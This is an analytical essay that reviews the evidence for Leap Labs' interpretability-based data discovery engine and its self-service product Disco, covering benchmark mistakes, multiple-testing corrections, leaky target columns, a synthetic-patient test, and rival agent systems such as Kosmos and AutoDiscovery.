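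The climate comparison contains a plainer mistake. Todorova and colleagues used survey answers from 4,635 people in 55 countries to predict belief in climate change, support for climate policy, willingness to share climate information on social media, and effort on a task that benefited the environment. Foxabbott and colleagues describe the earlier study's 0.74 for sharing as a classification accuracy in their text, but list it as an R² in their table and average it with the other three scores. These are different measures, and it's unclear which one the engine's 0.73 is. Without the sharing target, the engine still leads by 0.403 to 0.377.

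The two analyses mostly agree on what predicts these beliefs. Todorova and colleagues identified environmentalist identity, trust in climate science, internal motivation and a country's level of human development, and the first three were also among the engine's top four predictors. In the engine's analysis, belief was also particularly low among people who had little trust in science and lived in countries in the top tenth of a climate-risk index. That tenth is only five or six of the 55 countries, so the pattern could reflect something else those countries have in common.

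Foxabbott and colleagues say the engine returned many patterns for each dataset, but they show only one from each, except for hearing loss, where they show two. Several of these repeat known results. People with hearing loss tended to have more lead in their blood and less vitamin E in their diet, as the original study had found. Ozone was higher in warm places with a lot of nitrogen oxide pollution, as atmospheric chemists would expect. Recovering known results is reassuring, but a few chosen examples can't show how many of the other patterns are false.

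That matters because the engine searches so many possibilities. If it tried 1,000 meaningless patterns and accepted every one with a p-value below 0.05, about 50 would pass by chance. Foxabbott and colleagues report no correction for this. Their definition of a discovery requires validation only on "the available data", and Faizi and colleagues describe a final check on the original dataset. If that dataset includes the rows that suggested the pattern, the check is partly circular, because the engine may have picked boundaries such as 50 and 66 that happened to fit those rows.

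A reader of the essay on LessWrong asked how Leap Labs decided that a pattern was significant, and suggested running the engine on a shuffled dataset to see how many patterns appeared by chance. The company does not seem to have replied, but it now advertises p-values adjusted for multiple testing in Disco, its later product.

Foxabbott and colleagues also note that the engine needed only a few hours, while the original papers took weeks or months. But the original researchers had to choose the questions and prepare the data, and the engine started from their work. More fundamentally, the benchmark mostly tests prediction, which other automated tools already do well. It offers much less evidence about discovery, which is what Leap Labs was selling.

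### Roots, sea winds and T cells

In its contest entry, the company claimed two novel discoveries, one in plant biology and one in meteorology.

The plant study was a collaboration with the Salk Institute in California and IPSiM, a plant science institute in Montpellier. It concerned a trade-off in root systems. A plant can run a direct root from its base to every root tip, which makes transport fast but uses a lot of material, or it can share routes and save material at the cost of longer journeys. The researchers described each root system by the value of α for which it came closest to minimising

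α × (total root length) + (1 − α) × (total distance from the base to the tips)

An α of 0 puts all the weight on fast transport, and an α of 1 puts it all on saving material. The team measured more than 10,000 seedlings of *Arabidopsis*, a small plant common in laboratories, with different mutations and nutrient supplies. They averaged about 15 plants at a time, which reduced some 180,000 measurements of root traits to about 12,000, and trained the model on 70% of the data.

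They first tried the engine on total root length, where they knew roughly what it should find. It correctly found that older seedlings had longer roots and that moving seedlings from plentiful to scarce nitrogen led to long roots. For α, it picked out the seedlings' age, a double mutant called hy5/chl1-5, and manganese. Seedlings that spent five days without manganese and then moved to a good supply had particularly low α.

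Faizi and colleagues compared eight manganese treatments and found that α fell as manganese rose. They did not see this with nitrogen, phosphorus or magnesium. They seem to have taken the manganese series from the original dataset, so the comparison is better described as a more detailed analysis than as the experimental validation they refer to. A further experiment tested two mutants, each lacking a protein that transports manganese. At least one is known to have less manganese in its roots, so the researchers expected a different α, but neither mutant's α differed from that of normal plants. The manganese effect may well be real, but its mechanism is unknown.

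The contest entry went much further, claiming "a novel combination of genotype and nutrient profile that dramatically improves root structures" and stressing its importance for crop yields, which nobody measured. The preprint treats the effects of the mutation and manganese as separate, and the team varied manganese only in normal plants and a different mutant. A lower α also isn't an improvement in itself, because it means the plant puts more resources into roots to get faster transport.

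Leap Labs reported that the engine took less than an hour, whereas its IPSiM collaborators would typically have spent months scrolling through such data in Excel. Manual work in Excel is a weak baseline for a machine-learning system. The reader who asked about significance worked in ecology and was shocked that the collaborators would use Excel, because statistical software was already widely used in ecology ten years earlier.

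The meteorology study, by Foxabbott, Mckee-Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Surface Layer Theory Departures in Marine Flux Profiles with Data-Driven Discovery*, included two scientists from the US National Center for Atmospheric Research. It tested Monin–Obukhov similarity theory, which most weather and climate models use to estimate how air and sea exchange heat and momentum. The theory gives the wind speed at height z as

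u(z) = (u\*/κ) × [ln(z/z₀) − ψ]

where u\* measures the drag at the surface, κ is a constant of about 0.4, z₀ measures the surface's roughness, and ψ corrects for how strongly the air resists or favours vertical mixing. Wind should therefore increase with height. The theory also assumes that the flow of heat is roughly the same at every height near the surface.

The data came from buoys off California and Florida that measured wind and heat at about 3 and 5 metres above the water. In nearly 20% of the observations, the wind was slower at 5 metres than at 3. For a typical sea surface, with ψ at zero, the theory predicts only about a 5% increase, so a small measurement error could reverse it. Random error doesn't explain the whole result well, though, because the anomalies were most common near the coast when the wind blew from the land.

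Foxabbott and colleagues linked the anomalies to three conditions: air adjusting to the sea after crossing the coast, waves travelling faster than the wind and pushing air along, and warm air lying over cold water. Their paper lists all three among the well-known exceptions to the theory. The scientists who ran the buoy project had already set out to build a replacement for the theory because they knew of its problems at sea. The study's useful contribution is to show where and how often the anomalies occur in these data, but the contest entry described it as "strong evidence disproving a foundational assumption of the field".

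Independent measurements from a coastal tower, reported in 2026, also violated the theory's assumptions about 60% of the time. The tower's instruments were 14 to 26 metres up, so the measurements support the claim that the assumptions often fail, but they don't test the patterns found in the buoy data.

In the immunology study, *Automated Discovery of Patterns in T-Cell Receptor Physicochemical Signatures*, Shams, Bishop and colleagues used published data on T-cell receptors, the proteins with which T cells recognise their targets. They used the engine to separate receptors that react to tumours from those that don't. It returned patterns that combined properties such as electric charge, hydrophobicity (how strongly a part repels water) and the length of CDR3, a loop that helps the receptor bind. A receptor has two chains, and over half of the patterns involved both, so Shams and colleagues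 concluded that researchers should consider the two together. But if each chain contributes equally many features, more than half of all possible pairs of features, and more than three-quarters of triples, involve both chains anyway.

All three studies are preprints. No independent team is known to have confirmed the specific patterns the studies report, and no laboratory seems to have tested the receptor patterns on living cells.

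### From patterns to causes

Another commenter on Rumbelow's essay questioned the whole approach. Rumbelow had suggested that the interpretability researcher Chris Olah was the first to propose learning about the world by interpreting models, in 2015. The commenter replied that statisticians had been trying to do this for decades and that the difficulties were well known. The commenter argued that the findings are believable only if the explanation accurately reflects the model and the model accurately reflects the process that produced the data. In the commenter's view, explanations almost certainly fail to do this, and models probably do too, because they often perform badly on data unlike their training set, where a model that had learned real causes should still work.

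The engine's design answers part of this objection. Once the engine proposes a pattern, anyone can count the rows that meet the conditions and compare their outcomes directly. If the pattern also holds in new data, it doesn't matter whether the explanation was faithful to the model or whether the model was any good. A poor explanation could still make the engine miss patterns. The objection also applies in full to the engine's "hypotheses", which depend on the model's extrapolation.

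Even a pattern that holds in new data may not be causal. Researchers can use a predictive pattern to estimate an outcome from the conditions they observe, but they need causal evidence to know what would happen if they changed those conditions. AST helps predict hepatitis C because the infection raises AST, so lowering someone's AST would not cure them. The distinction doesn't affect a diagnostic test, but it matters a great deal for vitamin E and hearing loss, because people who get more vitamin E may also have healthier habits or quieter jobs. Foxabbott and colleagues describe the hearing-loss patterns as "inputs that minimise risk", which is easy to read as advice. The manganese result is stronger evidence of causation, but that is because the biologists decided how much manganese each plant received.

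The commenter proposed several tests:

- Feed the model extreme values and check that it responds realistically.
- Add decoy columns that correlate with the target but cannot affect it, because someone generated them after collecting the data. If the engine treats them as important, its results don't identify causes.
- Repeat the analysis with different subsets of the data, models and settings, and with several interpretation methods.
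- Start with synthetic data whose true structure is known, and check that the engine recovers it.

The benchmark includes none of these, and Leap Labs doesn't seem to have answered the comment. The synthetic test would have been especially useful because it could measure how many real patterns the engine misses and how many false ones it reports.

Data from a new place would be another good test, because rows held back from the same dataset can resemble the training data even when data from another hospital does not. *Glyph* (2026), which presents an interpretability engine for clinical data, covers an internal test set and two outside sites. One of its variables was positive in about 15% of cases in the discovery data and 14% in the internal test set, but in 55% at one of the outside sites.

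Leap Labs recommends the engine especially for fields with little reliable background knowledge. But *On the definition and importance of interpretability in scientific machine learning* (2025) defines interpretability as understanding a mechanism, and questions whether interpretable discovery is possible without prior knowledge. The company's own studies fit that doubt fairly well. Meteorologists could explain the buoy patterns because they already knew how waves, coasts and cold water disturb the wind, while the plant biologists can't yet explain their manganese effect.

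## Disco and the competition from AI agents, 2026

In 2025 Leap Labs was still negotiating its first industry pilots, and its entry for the AI Conference contest listed 11 scientific collaborations. By 2026 anyone with an email address could use the engine through a self-service version called Disco. AI agents, which are language models that plan tasks and carry them out with software tools, could use it too.

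The user uploads a table and names a target column. Disco trains models on some of the rows, extracts patterns, tests them on the remaining rows and can then compare those that hold up with published research. A run usually takes 3 to 15 minutes. Disco accepts tables of up to 5 gigabytes, but not images or documents.

Glama's *Disco*, a copy of the company's documentation in a directory of tools for agents, gives these prices as of October 2026:

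| Plan | Monthly price | Monthly credits |
|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | 10 |
| Researcher | $49 | 500 |
| Team | $199 | 2,000 |

Extra credits cost 10 cents each, so a subscription saves almost nothing per credit. In the company's example, a private run on a 10.5-megabyte table with 25 columns costs 55 credits, or $5.50. That exceeds the free allowance, but the Researcher plan would cover nine such runs a month. Leap Laboratories' *Disco*, apparently an older copy of the documentation, lists the same monthly prices with a tenth of the credits.

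Public runs are free, but Leap Labs publishes their data and results and fixes their "analysis depth" at 2. Private runs can use a depth of up to the number of columns minus two, and the company says deeper runs find more of the less obvious interactions.

Disco runs are public by default, and the quick-start example doesn't change that setting, so a researcher who copied it to analyze a table of patient records would publish them. Private runs, by default, skip the language models that judge novelty. According to PyPI's *Disco Python SDK*, the company's documentation on the main site for Python packages, Disco then labels every pattern "confirmatory", the same label it gives to a known result. A user could easily conclude that a dataset held nothing new when Disco had not assessed the novelty of its patterns.

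Agents connect to Disco through MCP, a common standard for giving language models access to outside tools. An agent can open an account, attach a payment card, buy credits, upload the data and fetch the results without anyone opening a browser. In its instructions for agents, *discovery-engine*, Leap Laboratories tells them to ask the user whether a run should be public or private, and to get approval for the cost of a private run. It also tells them "Never begin with your own data analysis", an instruction the company stands to gain from because it charges by the run.

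There is little public evidence of how well Disco sells. Extruct AI's *Leap Laboratories Analysis*, a company-database entry, lists $3 million in seed funding from Speedinvest, dated January 2023. That would put the funding before the charitable grants of April 2023, but the date may be a placeholder for the founding year. No later funding round or named paying customer seems to be public.

### Nine thousand subgroups

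Disco's main statistical problem is the number of patterns it could report. Leap Labs gives the example of a table with 17 features, which form 136 pairs and 680 triples. If each feature is divided into about eight bands or categories, each pair gives some 66 combinations, such as "aged 45 to 65 with low cholesterol". The whole table then has about 9,000 two-way combinations and roughly 350,000 three-way combinations.

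A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no real effect. If a table contained no real effects, a researcher who tested all 9,000 two-way subgroups and accepted every result with a p-value below 0.05 would expect about 450 false positives (9,000 × 0.05). The three-way combinations would add about 17,500 more. Many of these would look convincing, because it is easy to invent an explanation afterwards for why, say, cholesterol matters in middle age.

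One remedy is to correct for the number of tests. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the standard way to control the false discovery rate (FDR), sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With m tests and a tolerated share of false findings q, it looks for the largest rank k at which

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ (k/m) × q

and accepts the results ranked 1 to k. Suppose that, with 9,000 tests and q at 5%, the 100th result is the last to qualify. Its p-value can be at most 100/9,000 × 0.05, or about 0.00056. Chance alone would put about five of 9,000 results below that line, and 100 are there, so roughly five of the 100 are probably false.

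The correction makes weak effects harder to find. If only one of the 9,000 subgroups had a real effect, its p-value would have to be below about 0.0000056.

Hold-out data reduces this problem. Suppose the engine searches the training rows, proposes 60 patterns, and tests only those on rows it has never used. The correction then has to cover 60 tests instead of 9,000, and a single real effect needs a p-value below about 0.0008. Testing on unused rows also removes the unfair advantage that boundaries fitting the training rows by chance may have had in the 2025 engine. But splitting the data leaves fewer rows for both the search and the test, which matters a lot in a dataset of a few hundred rows.

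Disco uses both remedies, and Glama's copy of the documentation names Benjamini–Hochberg as the correction. Each pattern comes with its raw and adjusted p-values. A reader of Rumbelow's 2025 essay had suggested a test on shuffled data, which would measure how many patterns appear by chance. Benjamini–Hochberg follows a similar logic but calculates the expected number.

Disco's statistical checks improve on the methods described in 2025, but some important details are missing. Leap Labs doesn't seem to say how many rows Disco holds out, what test produces the raw p-values or how many candidates reach that test. The correction for multiple testing also appears to cover only one run at a time, so it would not account for a user trying ten target columns and writing up the most exciting result. The same problem could arise when users run the same data again at greater depth, as the company encourages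 them to do.

Anyone could check the error control for free by shuffling the target column, which destroys any real relationship with the other columns, and then doing a public run. If the procedure works as described, about 95% of such runs should return no significant patterns at the 5% level.

The company's sample result doesn't help much. Leap Laboratories presents it as real Disco output from a table of 5,012 crop measurements. In it, yields are 34% above average when humidity is 72–89% and wind is below 12 km/h, with a raw p-value of 0.0004. The 847 matching rows average 8.7 tonnes per hectare, compared with 6.5 overall, and the standard deviation of the whole table is 2.1. Even if only 85 of the matching rows were in the hold-out set, the difference in averages would be nearly ten standard errors, and any ordinary test would give a p-value many orders of magnitude smaller. The numbers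 may be an illustration mislabelled as real output.

The sample also has the same problem as the 2025 hepatitis pattern. Disco describes the crop result as a new interaction, in which low wind "amplifies the benefit" of humidity, but the effect size compares the matching rows only with the whole table, so humidity alone might account for all of it. However, the instructions for agents recommend a plot that shows each condition separately and both together, which would let a careful user see whether the second condition adds anything.

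### Columns that restate the target

Neither hold-out data nor FDR correction protects against a pattern that is true by definition. Leap Labs gives an example from FAERS, the US database of side effects reported for medicines. Each report has columns for whether the case was serious, whether the patient died and whether the patient went to hospital. A case counts as serious if the patient died. If the target is "serious" and the user leaves "death" in the table, Disco will find that death predicts seriousness. The pattern will hold perfectly in the held-out rows and have a tiny p-value.

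Such columns also hinder real discoveries. A model that can get the answer from one column is unlikely to learn subtle patterns from the others, so the engine may have nothing else to extract.

Leap Laboratories tells users to remove copies of the target, its component parts and anything calculated from it. If the target is profit, they have to remove both revenue and cost. It also tells them to remove identifiers, such as patient numbers, and columns that repeat other features, such as body mass index in a table that already has height and weight. The company calls this the most important step for getting meaningful results.

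The list leaves out columns filled in after the outcome, which are common and harder to spot. For example, a drug that doctors prescribe only after a diagnosis reveals the diagnosis as effectively as a column that restates it. To spot such a column, a user has to know how the data was collected. Disco is therefore not really free of "biases or assumptions", despite the company's advertising, because somebody has to decide what counts as a trivial answer before the search begins.

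### The synthetic patients

The company's main evidence that agents need Disco is a test described in its post *The Patterns That Agents Miss*. Leap Labs generated 5,000 synthetic patient records, planted five effects in them, and gave the data to Disco and 18 other data-analysis tools, with a single prompt for the rivals. Two of the effects were interactions, one that raised the outcome by 30 points and one that lowered it by 35. Disco estimated them at +29 and −32. The company says Disco was the only tool to find all five effects, and that most of the others "confidently reported wrong results".

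An agent could miss an interaction by examining one condition at a time. Suppose an outcome rises by 30 points only in people who meet two conditions, and a tenth of those who meet the first also meet the second. An agent that examines the first condition alone will see an average rise of 3 points and may well move on. To find the 30-point rise, it has to examine the two conditions together, and it has no particular reason to choose that pair out of 136.

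The test also supplies the known right answers that the 2025 benchmark by Foxabbott and colleagues lacked.

But the comparison used only one dataset, which Leap Labs made. The planted effects were the kind of rule Disco is built to report, in which the outcome jumps when a few features all meet certain conditions. Real effects often change gradually or depend on something nobody measured. The rival agents were also on free plans, which may provide weaker models or less computing time, and they got one prompt with no follow-up. A scientist who suspected an interaction would have asked the agent to look for one.

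The planted interactions were large, too. If the outcome was yes or no and 250 patients met one interaction's conditions, the standard error would be about 3 points, so a 30-point effect would be almost ten times the standard error. A short program that tried all 9,000 two-way subgroups could find an effect of that size without a neural network. The result shows that searching systematically helps, but it's weak evidence that Disco's undisclosed extraction method is better than a simple search.

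Programs of this sort already exist. Computer scientists working on "significant pattern mining" have spent years building software that searches for combinations of conditions and controls the number of false findings. They also test it on synthetic data, in one case with 50 planted patterns. They often run into redundancy, where one real effect produces many overlapping significant patterns, so a report can contain many more patterns than there are effects to discover.

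The score for finding the five effects also doesn't account for false ones, so a tool could get full marks by reporting everything. Leap Labs doesn't appear to have repeated the test with later models, and agents have improved so quickly that the other 18 tools' old scores are a poor guide to what their successors can do.

### Kosmos and AutoDiscovery

Some agent systems do search systematically, but in a different way. Kosmos, from the company Edison Scientific, starts with a dataset and a broad research objective. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) describe runs of up to 12 hours in which many agents analyse the data, read papers and propose new hypotheses. The agents record what they learn in a shared, structured "world model" so that later agents can build on earlier results. In an average run, they execute 42,000 lines of code and read 1,500 papers. Each statement in the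 final report links to the code or paper that supports it.

Independent scientists judged 79.4% of the Kosmos statements they checked to be accurate. Accuracy was about 86% for data analysis and 82% for claims from the literature, but only 58% for statements that combined evidence into an interpretation. This is a serious weakness, because the interpretations are usually what a scientist would want to publish. Disco's patterns are more limited but easier to check, since anyone with the table can count the rows. Its judgments of novelty are closer to the interpretations Kosmos often got wrong, because a language model has to decide what the literature does and doesn't contain.

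AutoDiscovery, from the Seattle non-profit research institute Ai2, needs no research question. A language model proposes a hypothesis, and the system measures the model's initial belief in it by repeatedly asking the model whether it is true (Agarwal, Majumder et al., *AutoDiscovery*, 2025). Agents then write and run code to test the hypothesis on the data, and the system measures the model's belief again. The size of the change is the "Bayesian surprise". A tree search spends more time on lines of inquiry that have produced large surprises, while still trying others.

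On 21 datasets, this method produced 5–29% more discoveries that surprised the language model than competing search methods did. Human experts found about two-thirds of the discoveries surprising. The experts' figure measures interest and can't be compared with Kosmos's 79.4%, because a surprising finding can be wrong. Searching for surprise may favour mistakes, because a bug in the analysis code or a fluke in a small subgroup is more likely than a correct result to contradict the model's expectations.

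Disco ranks patterns by their effect on the target and assesses their novelty afterwards, so a language model's priors don't influence the search. However, Kosmos and AutoDiscovery can test ideas that don't fit Disco's format, such as a change over time or a new variable calculated from several existing ones.

### Whether agents replace Disco or use it

The argument for replacing Disco with an AI agent is that Leap Labs' documentation describes most of the method, and a capable agent can write a subgroup search with a hold-out set and a Benjamini–Hochberg correction in a few minutes. Leap Labs nevertheless tells agents that they can't reproduce Disco's results by writing code. An agent may also have more knowledge of the subject than Disco, which would help it remove columns that restate the target or recognise a result that makes no physical sense.

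Scientists may already have such an agent. Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists* advertises Claude Science, an app that runs analyses and searches databases. The plan offers standard seats free to 10,000 scientists in verified research groups, and premium seats for $15 a month, less than a third the price of Disco's Researcher plan.

Other competitors have far more money than Leap Labs. The Next Web's *Ex-DeepMind researchers raised $50M to build AI* (2026) reports on Inherent, another London company, whose platform pairs people with self-improving agents for open-ended discovery. *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop raises a $1.2B seed to automate research* (Stanciuc, December 2026) describes a company founded by four former AI leaders at Google to build AI that runs experiments. Its first funding round was 400 times the $3 million listed for Leap Labs.

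The opposite argument is that better agents will use more tools. Programmers don't write a new statistics library for every project, and agents can also save time and money by calling a tested one. Rumbelow has argued that language models handle raw scientific data badly but do much better with a specialised tool, and Disco's connection for agents lets them use it as that tool. Claude, for example, can already connect to outside research platforms.

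Agents are also inconsistent. *Autonomous Scientific Discovery via Iterative Meta-Reflection* (2026) tested DiscoPER, a discovery agent that is a different system from Disco despite the similar name, on a benchmark with nine known patterns. The agent recovered eight of the patterns with Claude Sonnet 4.5, four with Claude Opus 4.6, three with GPT-5.4, and two with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which ran without vision. Opus is the larger and newer Claude model, but it proposed fewer of the right hypotheses, though a slightly higher share of its hypotheses had support in the data. These models are now old, and eight out of nine is a good score for an agent, but a scientist would not want the number of discoveries in a dataset to depend so heavily on which model the agent used.

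False leads are also expensive in laboratory science. Zitnik (2026) points out in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that a computer can check a candidate solution in mathematics at almost no cost, while a biological experiment is slow, costly and only partly informative. Laboratories have confirmed findings from several AI systems, but evidence for the full cycle from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis is still often anecdotal. If agents produce hypotheses much faster than laboratories can test them, a tool that reliably removes the false ones becomes more valuable.

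The case for using a tool is stronger than the case for using Disco in particular. Agents can call free pattern-mining software just as easily, and hold-out testing and FDR correction are standard methods. Leap Labs does own its method of extracting patterns from trained models. This might give Disco an advantage in tables with hundreds of columns, where trying every combination is impossible, but the test on synthetic patients was too easy to show it.
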